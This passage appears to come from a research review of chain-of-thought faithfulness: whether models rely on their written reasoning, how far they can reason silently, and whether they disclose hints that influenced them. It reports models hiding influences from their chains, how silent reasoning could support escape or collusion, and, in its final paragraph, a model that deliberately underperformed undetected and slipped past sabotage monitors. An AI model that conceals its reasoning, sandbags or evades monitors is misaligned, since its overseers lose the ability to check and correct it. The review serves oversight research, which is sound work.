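| HellaSwag | 50 → 74 | 45 → 34 | no limit → 69 |
| TruthfulQA | 28 → 46 | 46 → 40 | no limit → 98 |
| LogiQA | 34 → 42 | 49 → 41 | no limit → no limit |
| MMLU | 50 → 53 | 41 → 44 | 100 → 83 |
| AQuA | 30 → 28 | 60 → 63 | no limit → no limit |

The larger model changed fewer answers than the smaller one on six of the eight sets, the same six where its direct accuracy was more than a few points higher. On the other two, MMLU and AQuA, direct accuracy was nearly the same and the larger model changed slightly more answers, though on both sets that increase is small enough to be chance. These results therefore don't show that larger models rely less on their written reasoning when they are no better at answering directly.

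On the first four sets, the fall is also no larger than expected from the ceiling. On ARC Easy, for example, the 7B model changed 47% of the answers it could have changed and the 70B model changed 56%. The drop from 24% to 9% is therefore poor evidence that the larger model relied on its reasoning less. The rise from 47% to 56% doesn't mean it relied on its reasoning more, because two answers that are rarely wrong are also rarely wrong on the same question, which pushes the share up.

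LogiQA is the best evidence of a real decline, because the ceiling doesn't apply there and the share of changed answers still fell by about seven points (roughly two and a half standard errors). Direct accuracy rose by eight points over the same range, so the larger model may have needed its written reasoning less often.

Bentham and colleagues suggest that something like this may happen in general. A more capable model may have absorbed the information its chain would contain and be able to use it without writing it out. They propose locating where the model stores the content of each step, altering it there, and checking whether this harms the answer more than random alterations do. If it does, the chain describes something the model uses, even though deleting the text makes no difference. In the slides for their paper, they leave open whether larger models' reasoning is less faithful or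 current methods can't find the evidence that it is faithful.

### Less faithfulness, or less evidence of it?

Sam Bowman, a co-author of both 2023 papers, wrote in the comments on their announcement that he didn't think the results clearly showed faithfulness falling with size. He thought there was only "less affirmative evidence for faithfulness" in larger models, partly for predictable reasons to do with the metric. He acknowledged that he was disagreeing with the announcement.

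When another commenter asked him to elaborate, Bowman said that, on a given task, deleting or truncating the chain does affect the answer less as models get larger. This undermines any argument that the chain can be trusted because the model needs it to reach its answer, and he considered such chains post-hoc in at least some sense. But he didn't think the results showed that the chains were misleading, for example by wrongly implying that changing some fact would have changed the answer. He added that a metric that needs the model to make mistakes is bound to work less well as models improve.

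Bowman's interpretation fits the numbers better than the post's. Written steps make less difference on tasks that a model already does well. Even a post-hoc chain can be accurate, so a smaller effect doesn't show that the steps are misleading.

A commenter then suggested that accuracy was a confounder, and proposed comparing models' faithfulness at a given level of performance. Bowman agreed about the confounder but warned that the measure gets noisier as performance improves, so even that comparison eventually becomes unreliable. He recommended other metrics or tasks for studying scale. He thought tests with misleading hints were less vulnerable to the problem, and that repeating the inserted-mistake test across model sizes would be informative. He couldn't promise that anyone would do it, because the teams involved were moving on to other work.

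Someone else proposed isolating the effect of size by comparing models of different sizes at points in training where they performed equally well. Bowman asked why that mattered, since people who worry about safety mostly use scale as a proxy for the best performance a developer can achieve. This is a fair reply if better performance really makes models rely less on their reasoning, because an overseer then has the same problem whatever the cause. But it doesn't help if better performance only hides the reliance from the test. An overseer would want to know which is happening, and can't tell from the same-answer rate.

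### Choosing a smaller model

One commenter objected to the advice to use a smaller model, arguing that nearly everyone will use the best-performing model and that the largest models are also the most likely to deceive people in dangerous ways. The commenter also worried that if larger models' chains of thought become less faithful, tests that look for deception by reading those chains could make the models seem less deceptive just because the chains reveal less.

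The replies defended measuring faithfulness first, because a developer who finds that a large model's reasoning is unfaithful on some high-stakes task can decline to use it there, or use a smaller model if one is good enough. One of the researchers noted that some addition problems were hard enough that even the largest models did not start to rely less on their written reasoning. People will give better models harder tasks, so some tasks near the edge of a model's abilities should always need written steps. Another reply applied this to deception, which may take more reasoning steps than simply doing the task and so be more likely to appear in the written reasoning.

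That reply depends on an explicit condition, that harder tasks always produce reasoning at least as faithful as easier ones do. The addition results support this. But a task can also be too hard for a model to use its written steps at all. On the multiple-choice tasks, the smallest models got the fewest questions right, yet they often changed fewer answers than the 13B model.

A commenter named Akash objected to the paper's optimistic summary that reasoning can be faithful if one chooses the model and task carefully. He pointed out that the paper's tests cannot confirm faithfulness, a limitation stated in the paper. The ceiling adds to his concern because a low score on easy questions doesn't establish unfaithfulness either.

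Bowman found the evidence overall "pretty discouraging" for ordinary chain of thought as a way to oversee models, mainly because of the tests with hints. He thought the next step was to look for training methods that would produce something like chain of thought or decomposition with better guarantees of faithfulness. How urgent this is depends partly on how many important tasks models can already do without writing out their reasoning.

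## Which tasks do models still need written steps for, and how fast is that changing?

In the 2023 experiment on model size, the largest model could answer most of the questions in six of the eight sets directly, so it often had little need for its chain of thought. Testing whether larger models rely on their written steps when they do need them requires a task that models can't answer directly. It also helps to know the correct content of every step, because then it is clear how changing a step should affect the answer. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, built such a task and ran it on 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

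### A task with known steps

Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and each problem lists a series of swaps, such as "swap 1 and 2". The model writes the contents of all four boxes after every swap and then gives the final arrangement. There are 300 problems at each of six lengths, from 2 to 24 swaps. The letters have 24 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time.

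To test whether the model relies on the written steps, Xin puts the start of a solution in the prompt, replaces its latest state with a different arrangement of the same letters, and has the model continue from there. In this example with four swaps, the replaced state is the one after the second swap.

| Swap | True state | State after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ABCD | ABCD |
| 1 and 2 | BACD | BACD |
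| 2 and 3 | BCAD | **DABC** |
| 1 and 4 | DCAB | CABD |
| 3 and 4 | DCBA | CADB |

A model that relies on the written state should answer CADB. If it answers DCBA, it has returned to the true states without noting this in its written steps. Xin measures reliance as the share of runs in which the later steps and the answer both follow from the replacement state. Most of the remaining runs end in another wrong arrangement or in no readable answer.

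Xin tested 25 models. Ten were from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which Xin tested at five sizes, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further as an assistant. The others were three sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 at eight stages of its training, and a compressed copy of one Qwen3 model.

The table gives percentages for the post-trained Qwen3 models. The first results column shows how often a model's own steps were correct up to the point where the edit would come.

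| Size | Correct steps | Direct answer correct, 2 swaps | Direct answer correct, 4 or more swaps | Followed the edit | Returned to the true states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22 | 9 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| 1.7B | 93 | 23 | 5 | 85 | 1 |
| 4B | 96 | 46 | 5 | 91 | 2 |
| 8B | 89 | 45 | 5 | 94 | 1 |
| 14B | 100 | 58 | 4 | 100 | 0 |

The models needed the written steps for longer problems. With them, the 14B model got nearly every problem right, even those with 24 swaps. Without them, it and every other model that could do the task at all well were guessing on problems with four or more swaps. Direct answers improved with model size only on the two-swap problems.

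The share of runs that followed the edit rose with model size in all three families. In Qwen3 it rose from 16% to 97% for the base models and from 18% to 100% for the post-trained ones, though post-training made little difference from 4B upwards. It rose from 27% to 98% in Gemma 3 between 1B and 12B, and from 7% to 73% in Llama 3 between 1B and 8B. Most of the rise came at the smaller sizes, and the curve Xin fits to the Qwen3 models passes its midpoint at about 1B parameters.

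### Reliance or competence

Across all 25 models, how often a model followed the edit correlated almost perfectly with how often its steps were correct (r = 0.99). Xin concludes that greater capability makes models rely more on their written steps, and that size matters mostly because larger models are more capable. For example, the 1.7B Qwen3 model and the 4B Gemma 3 model got nearly the same share of steps right, and each followed the edit 85% of the time.

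However, a model only counts as following the edit if it carries out the remaining swaps correctly, so one that can't do swaps will score low however much it relies on the text. The eight OLMo 2 checkpoints are an extreme case. Each got its own steps right in less than 20% of runs, and all are near the bottom on both measures, which also helps make the correlation so high.

Xin tries to correct for this by counting only the problems on which the model's own steps were right up to the edit. Among the 12 models that could do the task reasonably well, reliance on the steps still rose with model size (rank correlation 0.80). Xin infers that smaller models' answers depend less on their steps even when those steps are right.

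That doesn't quite follow. The correction covers the steps before the edit, but the model still has to get the later steps right, and small models make more mistakes in those too.

The share of runs that returned to the true states is more informative, because a model that ignored the written state and worked out the answer internally would return to them. This share was at most 6% for every model with a published figure. For the smallest Qwen3 models it was 3% or 4%, about what random guessing would produce. So there is little sign that small models ignored the written state; they mostly made mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that models up to 14B depend on the written state in this task, and weaker evidence that the larger of them depend on it more.

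The two-swap problems also show that a model that can skip the steps may still follow them. The post-trained 14B model failed to follow the edit in only about seven of 1,800 runs. Even if all seven were two-swap problems, it followed the edit on about 98% of two-swap problems, although it could solve 58% of them without written steps. The same-answer rate that Lanham and colleagues used would be about 58% on these problems, which would suggest that the model often did not need its chain. Xin expects reliance on short chains to fall eventually as direct answers improve, but these figures show no sign of that yet.

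These results come from one synthetic task and a single author. No model was larger than 14B parameters, and the largest ones already score close to 100%, so we can't tell from the data whether reliance falls again at larger sizes. Xin also switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes a long chain of thought before it replies. The prompt presents the edited state as part of a solution to be continued, so little in the prompt would lead a model to check it.

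### Difficulty relative to the model

Xin's result is compatible with the inverse scaling that Lanham and colleagues found, because the two experiments used tasks of different difficulty. Written steps can be redundant when a model can do the task internally. If the task needs more steps than the model can do internally, the model has to use what it writes, and a more capable model does so with fewer mistakes. A claim that reliance on written steps rises or falls with scale means little unless we know how hard the task is for those models.

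Xin cites an experiment in which Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted errors into the mathematical reasoning of 13 models. Larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones. Larger models therefore seem to recover from bad steps in mathematics but follow them in the box task.

Xin argues that a capable model can recalculate a quantity after an arithmetic error because the error usually contradicts something in the question. In the box task, the replaced state is a possible arrangement, and Xin argues that a model could recover only by silently redoing every swap from the start. This seems to overstate the difference, since the line before the edit in the example above still shows BACD, and redoing one swap restores BCAD. Models may follow the edit partly because they learn from the format to continue from the last line. Even so, the two findings don't conflict, because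 a model can be good at correcting errors it has reason to notice and still depend on written results it has no reason to doubt.

### The argument from necessity

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between needing to write out reasoning and merely tending to do so, which leads to an argument for trusting chains of thought more when the task requires them. A language model produces each token, a word or piece of a word, by passing information through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before producing a token. When a task needs more steps than that, the model must write down intermediate results and read them back. An overseer can then look for those results in the text.

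Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) apply this to models that try to avoid detection. As Xin summarises their argument, models struggle to evade monitors when the task makes a chain of thought necessary. The evidence on newer models is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its latest flagship model's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did, but that the model did not seem able to hide reasoning that a task required.

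The argument has gaps even if the premise about layers is right. A model might write its intermediate results in a form that people can't read, or hide them in text that seems to be about something else. A model also needs written steps only for the part of its reasoning that takes many steps, so it can write out a long calculation and leave out a simple consideration that determined which calculation it did.

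This suggests that the benefit of decomposition depends on the task. When a model can't do a task without written steps, it already has to rely heavily on an ordinary chain of thought, so decomposition can't increase that reliance as much. The conflict between an overseer's need for decomposition and the resulting loss of accuracy should therefore be sharpest on tasks that a model can do without written steps, and it should spread as models become able to do more tasks that way. This is an inference from experiments on ordinary chains of thought.

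### How many steps fit between written words

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) expresses the premise about layers as a quantity called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. It can be calculated from the model's design alone.

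The result depends on which intermediate steps count as interpretable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard. Roughly, a step counts as interpretable if its output is text and the model first learned to produce such text by imitating human writing. Later training doesn't change whether a step counts, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible, so people may be unable to read the reasoning of a model with low opaque serial depth.

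For a standard model, the fuller account from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Sheffield and colleagues work, gives the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of values that represent each token inside the model, n is the length of the context in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, d = 8,192 and n = 131,072 has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the layers doubles this figure, but doubling d adds less than 5%.

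Developers have mostly made models more capable without adding much depth. Redwood Research finds that depth has grown slowly among open-weight models in recent years, and that no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. A change of design could increase depth much faster. If a model passed its internal state from one step to the next instead of writing text, its depth would be multiplied by the number of such steps. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token, would increase depth in a similar way, but by less.

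Depth limits how many operations a model can do in sequence, but knowing a model's depth isn't enough to tell which tasks it still needs written steps for. Two models of equal depth can perform very differently, because one may have learned better shortcuts or memorised more facts, so researchers have to test the models to find out.

### Horizons without a chain of thought

One way to summarise such tests is the no-CoT time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model gets right half the time when it answers directly. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) reports horizons for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). It extends earlier research by Ryan Greenblatt and uses 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use and several safety-relevant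 skills.

The researchers used prompts and limits on the reply format to stop the models from writing any reasoning before the answer. They then estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of human times.

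For each model, they fitted a curve of the form

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln t)),

where t is the human time and b is negative, since longer tasks are harder. The horizon is the time at which P is one half, which is t = e^(−a/b).

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, and the frontier horizon had doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). The researchers also measured difficulty without relying on human times, by counting the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve each question. On that scale, GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens and the doubling time was 437 days. The trend in human time changed little when the researchers dropped any one model or used only questions with measured times.

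Ward and colleagues treat the horizon as a lower bound on what models can do silently. Reasoning models rarely have to answer at once, so being made to do so may hold them back. A model could also conceal some reasoning in text that looks innocent. Some of the questions test recall, though, and the horizon overstates how much reasoning a model did if it had memorised something that a person may spend minutes working out. The researchers don't claim that models hide reasoning in practice, and they note that some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

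### Horizons when models may write

Horizons have grown faster when models are allowed to write. Ward and colleagues compare their trend with one from Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who found that horizons on software tasks doubled every 182 days. The two trends diverge after GPT-4, which Ward and colleagues explain by saying that most gains since then have come from written reasoning.

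If both rates held, the horizon with writing would grow about fourfold in a year, while the horizon without it would double. The horizon without writing, as a fraction of the horizon with it, would then halve roughly every year. By this measure, models were becoming more dependent on written steps for the longest tasks they could do, even though they needed them for fewer short tasks. The comparison is rough because the two trends come from different tasks, and the software tasks also let models use tools and see the results.

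More recent figures for models that are allowed to write out steps show a similar trend. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that frontier models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its previous estimate, in November 2025, was 8 months. It says that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview have since done significantly better than the newer trend.

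### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems to have extended the time horizon for silent reasoning much faster than the earlier trend predicted. *Think Fast*, the paper that Ward and colleagues summarise, gave a median forecast of a 7-minute horizon by 2028. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), estimates the model's horizon at between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes.

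The range is wide because the benchmarks had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the follow-up's 37 benchmarks. When a model does well on tasks of almost every length, the fitted curve is nearly flat, b is close to zero, and −a/b becomes very sensitive to small changes. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them.

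| Benchmarks included | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The 31 with short answers | 2.5 hours | 60 seconds |
| The same 31 plus 10 imaginary long ones | 19 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

A commenter objected that the fitted curve doesn't predict complete failure on long tasks, so the assumption needs other evidence. The researchers replied that the curve isn't very informative when so many tasks are saturated, and that Astra already fails many shorter puzzles. They acknowledged that the approach wasn't very principled. The median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, depending on the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead gave about 9 minutes, which is probably too low because those benchmarks contain the tasks that Astra does best.

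The 80% horizon depends much less on the assumption. With or without the imaginary benchmarks, Astra succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about a minute or a minute and a half. The half-hour figure for silent reasoning refers to tasks on which the model fails as often as it succeeds. Anyone who needs reliable answers would still want it to write out its steps on much shorter tasks.

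The results for individual benchmarks show where direct answers improved. These are the percentages of questions each model got right without a chain of thought.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ups that take several hops | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
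| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

Astra handled look-ups of up to ten hops with perfect accuracy. Swapping letters between boxes is a different task, but it also requires one step after another, so the limit of fewer than four swaps that Xin found in models up to 14B may not apply to the largest current models. Models still mostly cannot solve grid puzzles, in which each entry constrains many others, without written steps.

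How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether a model needs written steps for it. Among the 16 benchmarks that gave a usable horizon for Astra, the estimates ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on a task that involves spotting sabotage in a record of another model's actions, a roughly 600-fold difference that a single average hides.

Separate tests of mathematics also point to a large increase. OpenAI reports that UK AISI measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had limited time for its tests and warns that its figure may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training. The follow-up to *Think Fast* gives a median estimate of 24 minutes for Astra on its mathematics benchmark, with an interval from 17 to 41 minutes.

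If Astra's overall horizon is between 15 and 40 minutes, it is 5 to 13 times as long as GPT-5.5's. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 373 days, that increase would take two to four years, but the two models are only about five months apart. The exact speed is uncertain, since the interval for GPT-5.5 alone runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The researchers also gave Astra, but not the older models, a special prompt that helped it answer immediately. Still, the improvement itself is hard to doubt, because Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks.

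### What might explain the jump

A deeper architecture would be one explanation. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with changes to Astra's architecture that increased its depth and made its chain of thought less revealing. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI is confident that architectural changes did not make the chain of thought less revealing. OpenAI instead links this to the model's greater ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how the model became so much better at doing so.

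The cause of the improvement matters for forecasting. If it was a one-off change in design, growth might return to its earlier pace until the next such change. If it was better training of an ordinary design, the old trend is probably a poor guide to the next few years. Outsiders can't tell which it was, because there is only one model and its design is unpublished.

### Computation over filler tokens

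Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), cited by Xin, showed that a model can also move some of its computation onto filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but unlike written intermediate results, it doesn't lengthen the sequence of steps before the answer.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a quick test of whether filler text improves answers given without written steps. The researchers added counting numbers (1, 2, 3...) to the end of the prompt and still had Astra answer immediately. With 500 numbers, its accuracy rose from 77% to about 89% on competition mathematics and by about 4 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. On one test of numerical reasoning about scheming, however, adding 10 numbers lowered accuracy by 14 points.

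This complicates the tests of reliance. A model may do better with a chain of thought because of the words themselves or because of the extra token positions. Deleting the chain removes both. Changing a step's content while keeping its length, as Xin did, is a better test of whether the model uses that content.

### What a few silent minutes allow

Ward and colleagues think three minutes of reasoning might be enough for some single decisions, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough for complex long-term plans, such as colluding with other copies of the model, but they expect 25 minutes would make much more subversion possible. Astra may already be in that range for some tasks.

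In the discussion of the Astra estimate, one commenter argued that even four minutes would let a person consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions might help, and that a model could repeat such reasoning many times during a long task. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes was still too short to plan an escape or evade good monitors if AI companies were moderately competent. Neither offered an experiment. The horizon doesn't resolve the disagreement because it measures single answers, not whether a model can combine many stretches of unwritten reasoning into one plan without leaving a written trace.

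Small influences on an answer can take hardly any reasoning. For example, a model could silently favour the option a user prefers and still write out every step that the task itself requires.

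## Do more capable models disclose what influenced their answers?

A model that relies on its written steps, as the larger Qwen3 models did in Xin's box task, may still not disclose what influenced those steps. Post-training made little difference to how much those models relied on their steps, but it could change what they disclose.

Factored decomposition keeps a misleading hint out of the contexts where the model does most of its reasoning. In 2023, it limited the loss of accuracy from a user's wrong suggestion to 9.2 points. Overseers would have less need for these separate contexts if more capable models reliably disclosed in their chain of thought when a hint had influenced them.

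Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, show how an undisclosed influence can distort a chain of thought. They tested five small models on yes/no questions and could usually predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it wrote anything. When they altered that activity to push the model towards the wrong answer, some chains supported the new answer with a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

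A hint in the prompt may not work the same way. If it does, separate contexts should mainly prevent invented premises. A conclusion that doesn't follow could still appear in recomposition, where a reader might notice it.

### The first tests on reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They found that models followed hints without mentioning them, and wrote reasoning that justified answers biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

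Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's chain mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it.

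Chen, Benton and colleagues also found that rewarding correct answers improved disclosure only modestly before the gains levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026).

Two other studies that Young describes give a more mixed picture. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that three reasoning models disclosed hints substantially more often than comparable ordinary models, but it used only one kind of hint, which tests deference to someone's opinion. Results from Cornish and Rogers (2025) show that disclosure can depend heavily on the type of hint. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

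### Twelve open-weight models

Young ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families, using 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another claimed that the model had chosen that option in an earlier conversation, and a third presented the option as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

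The five hints that added text to the prompt changed 10,276 answers. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. Many of these models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table lists only those active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Accuracy without hints (%) | Disclosed the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
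| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 37 | 90.9 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.1 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 | 73.3 | 81.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 11 | 87.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 86.9 | 74.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 86.8 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 84.6 | 68.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 3 | 72.5 | 62.8 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9 | 72.4 | 60.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7 | 67.7 | 56.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 79.0 | 56.3 |
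| Seed-1.6-Flash | undisclosed | 71.8 | 39.7 |

The number of active parameters explained almost none of the variation in disclosure (R² = 0.07). Young concludes that training method and model family matter more than size. The two models with 32 billion active parameters differed in disclosure by about 25 points. The newer DeepSeek and Qwen models disclosed more than the older ones from the same families.

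The evidence that training method affects disclosure is weaker than the evidence against an effect of size, because no two of these models differ only in training method. Young also cites the gap between the two OLMo models as evidence that training matters more than scale, but the larger model's disclosure rate was 24 points higher, which if anything suggests the opposite.

Parameter count is also a poor measure of capability when the models come from different developers and generations. Accuracy without hints is a more direct measure, and the more accurate models tended to disclose more (r = 0.69). With only 12 models, this correlation could easily reflect something else, such as newer models being both more accurate and better trained. Still, these results don't suggest that more capable models disclose less.

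### How often a hint works unnoticed

The disclosure rate covers only the answers that a hint changed. An overseer also needs to know how often hints change answers in the first place:

share of answers changed without disclosure = share changed × (1 − disclosure rate).

Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5 had similar disclosure rates, but hints changed 44.6% of Qwen's answers and 20.2% of MiniMax's. As a result, about 14% of Qwen's answers and 5% of MiniMax's changed without disclosure. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest disclosure rate of any model, but hints changed only 22.4% of its answers, so about 14% of its answers also changed without disclosure.

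Factored decomposition is meant to reduce the first factor, the share of answers that hints change. There is some evidence that this share grows with model size. In Young's study, the four models that hints influenced most all had at least 27 billion active parameters, while the three least influenced models of known size had 10 billion or fewer. Young also cites Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023), who found that larger models were more sycophantic. So answering subquestions in separate contexts could become more useful as models grow, even if they disclose hints at the same rate or slightly more often.

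### Mentioning a hint and admitting its influence

Young's results depend heavily on how disclosure is judged. Overall disclosure was 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 82.6% with a second method, which searched each chain for telltale phrases, such as mentions of a professor's opinion, and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The gap was wider for hints that cited a professor, where Claude's judgments gave 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3% for the same chains. Most of those chains apparently mentioned the professor, but Claude often judged that they did not present the professor's view as a reason for the answer.

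OLMo-3.1-32B falls from third to ninth between the two methods and Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh to first, although Young says that the models' relative ranking is stable. The link with accuracy is more robust, with a correlation of 0.75 under the second method.

Differences in method may also explain why DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of hints in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. Young's study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of disclosure. DeepSeek may also have updated the model between the two studies.

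How much disclosure an overseer sees also depends on which text they read. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of their final replies. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its traces and none of its replies. The prompt asked for exactly one option, so a model had little reason to discuss the hint again in its reply, although Young calls this suppression. Factored decomposition with a reasoning model would also miss disclosures in the traces if recomposition received only the final subanswers.

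### Size within one family

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared three Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters. Comparing models from one family removes many of the differences that complicate Young's study. A monitor model read each chain and predicted what the answer would have been without the hint. The score penalises both missed influences and false alarms:

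G-mean = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared).

The smallest and largest models both scored 35%. If there were no false alarms, the monitor caught only about 12% of influenced answers at that score. The 30B model disclosed influence more often than the largest model, but it also reported influence more often when there was none. In another experiment, having GPT-OSS-120B reason for longer didn't reliably raise its score.

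Hase and Potts then trained the models to disclose a hint's influence. When the monitor's prediction was wrong, they had the model rewrite its chain of thought to state that influence, then trained it to prefer the new version. On hints not used in training, the 4B model's score rose to 61% and the 235B model's to 70%. Larger models didn't disclose more by default, but they learned to do so somewhat better.

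This training could be an alternative to decomposition that sacrifices less accuracy, since it usually lowered accuracy by only one or two points. However, it makes a model report a hint's influence without making it resist the hint, whereas factored decomposition is supposed to change the answer itself. In one example, a user asks whether eating their husband's last doughnut was wrong and says they think the answer is no. The trained model explains why it would say yes, says it will adjust its response to match the user's view, and answers no, as it did before training.

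The training also helped little with hints against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. The 235B model's score on these hints rose only from 53% to 57%, even though its training had included them.

### What reasoning training changes

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. They estimated from each model's internal state when it had settled on the right answer, and checked whether the chain had stated that answer yet. The two agreed on this share of steps:

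| Size | Ordinary model (%) | Reasoning version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 72 | 72 |
| 14B | 50 | 56 |
| 32B | 66 | 56 |

Neither size nor reasoning training had a consistent effect. Some of the variation may come from the measurement, since the ordinary models' agreement on one question set fell from 90% at 7B to 19% at 14B, then returned to 90% at 32B. The test also measures when a model settles on its answer, and a model that settles early may still admit later in the chain that a hint influenced it.

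Developers also train models to reason in fewer tokens, because long chains are slow and expensive. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether shorter chains leave out more, using three training methods on three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

What they call faithfulness is how much a chain helps another model predict the first model's answers to related questions. If a is the predictor's accuracy, the score is

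(a with the chain − a without it) / (1 − a without it).

For instance, if the chain raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is one third. This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, mostly because the trained models became less consistent when asked the same question repeatedly. One model originally predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for almost nobody else. After training, it also predicted diabetes about half the time for prediabetic patients and a quarter of the time for patients with normal glucose. Its chains still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but this no longer predicted its answers well.

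Monitorability, which here means whether a monitor can tell from the chain that a hint changed the answer, fell less. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at most 0.08 when the hint was the user's own preference, even with chains up to 70% shorter. When the hint was what most doctors or colleagues believed, it usually fell by 0.1 or less, but it fell by more than 0.2 in all three models under the tightest length limit.

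Some of the shortened chains no longer mentioned the hint. Others presented it as support for a medical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma". In one model, such cases rose from 11% to 37% of the answers that matched the hint. A keyword search would count these chains as disclosing the hint, although a reader would not learn that it had caused the answer.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has better control over what it writes there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

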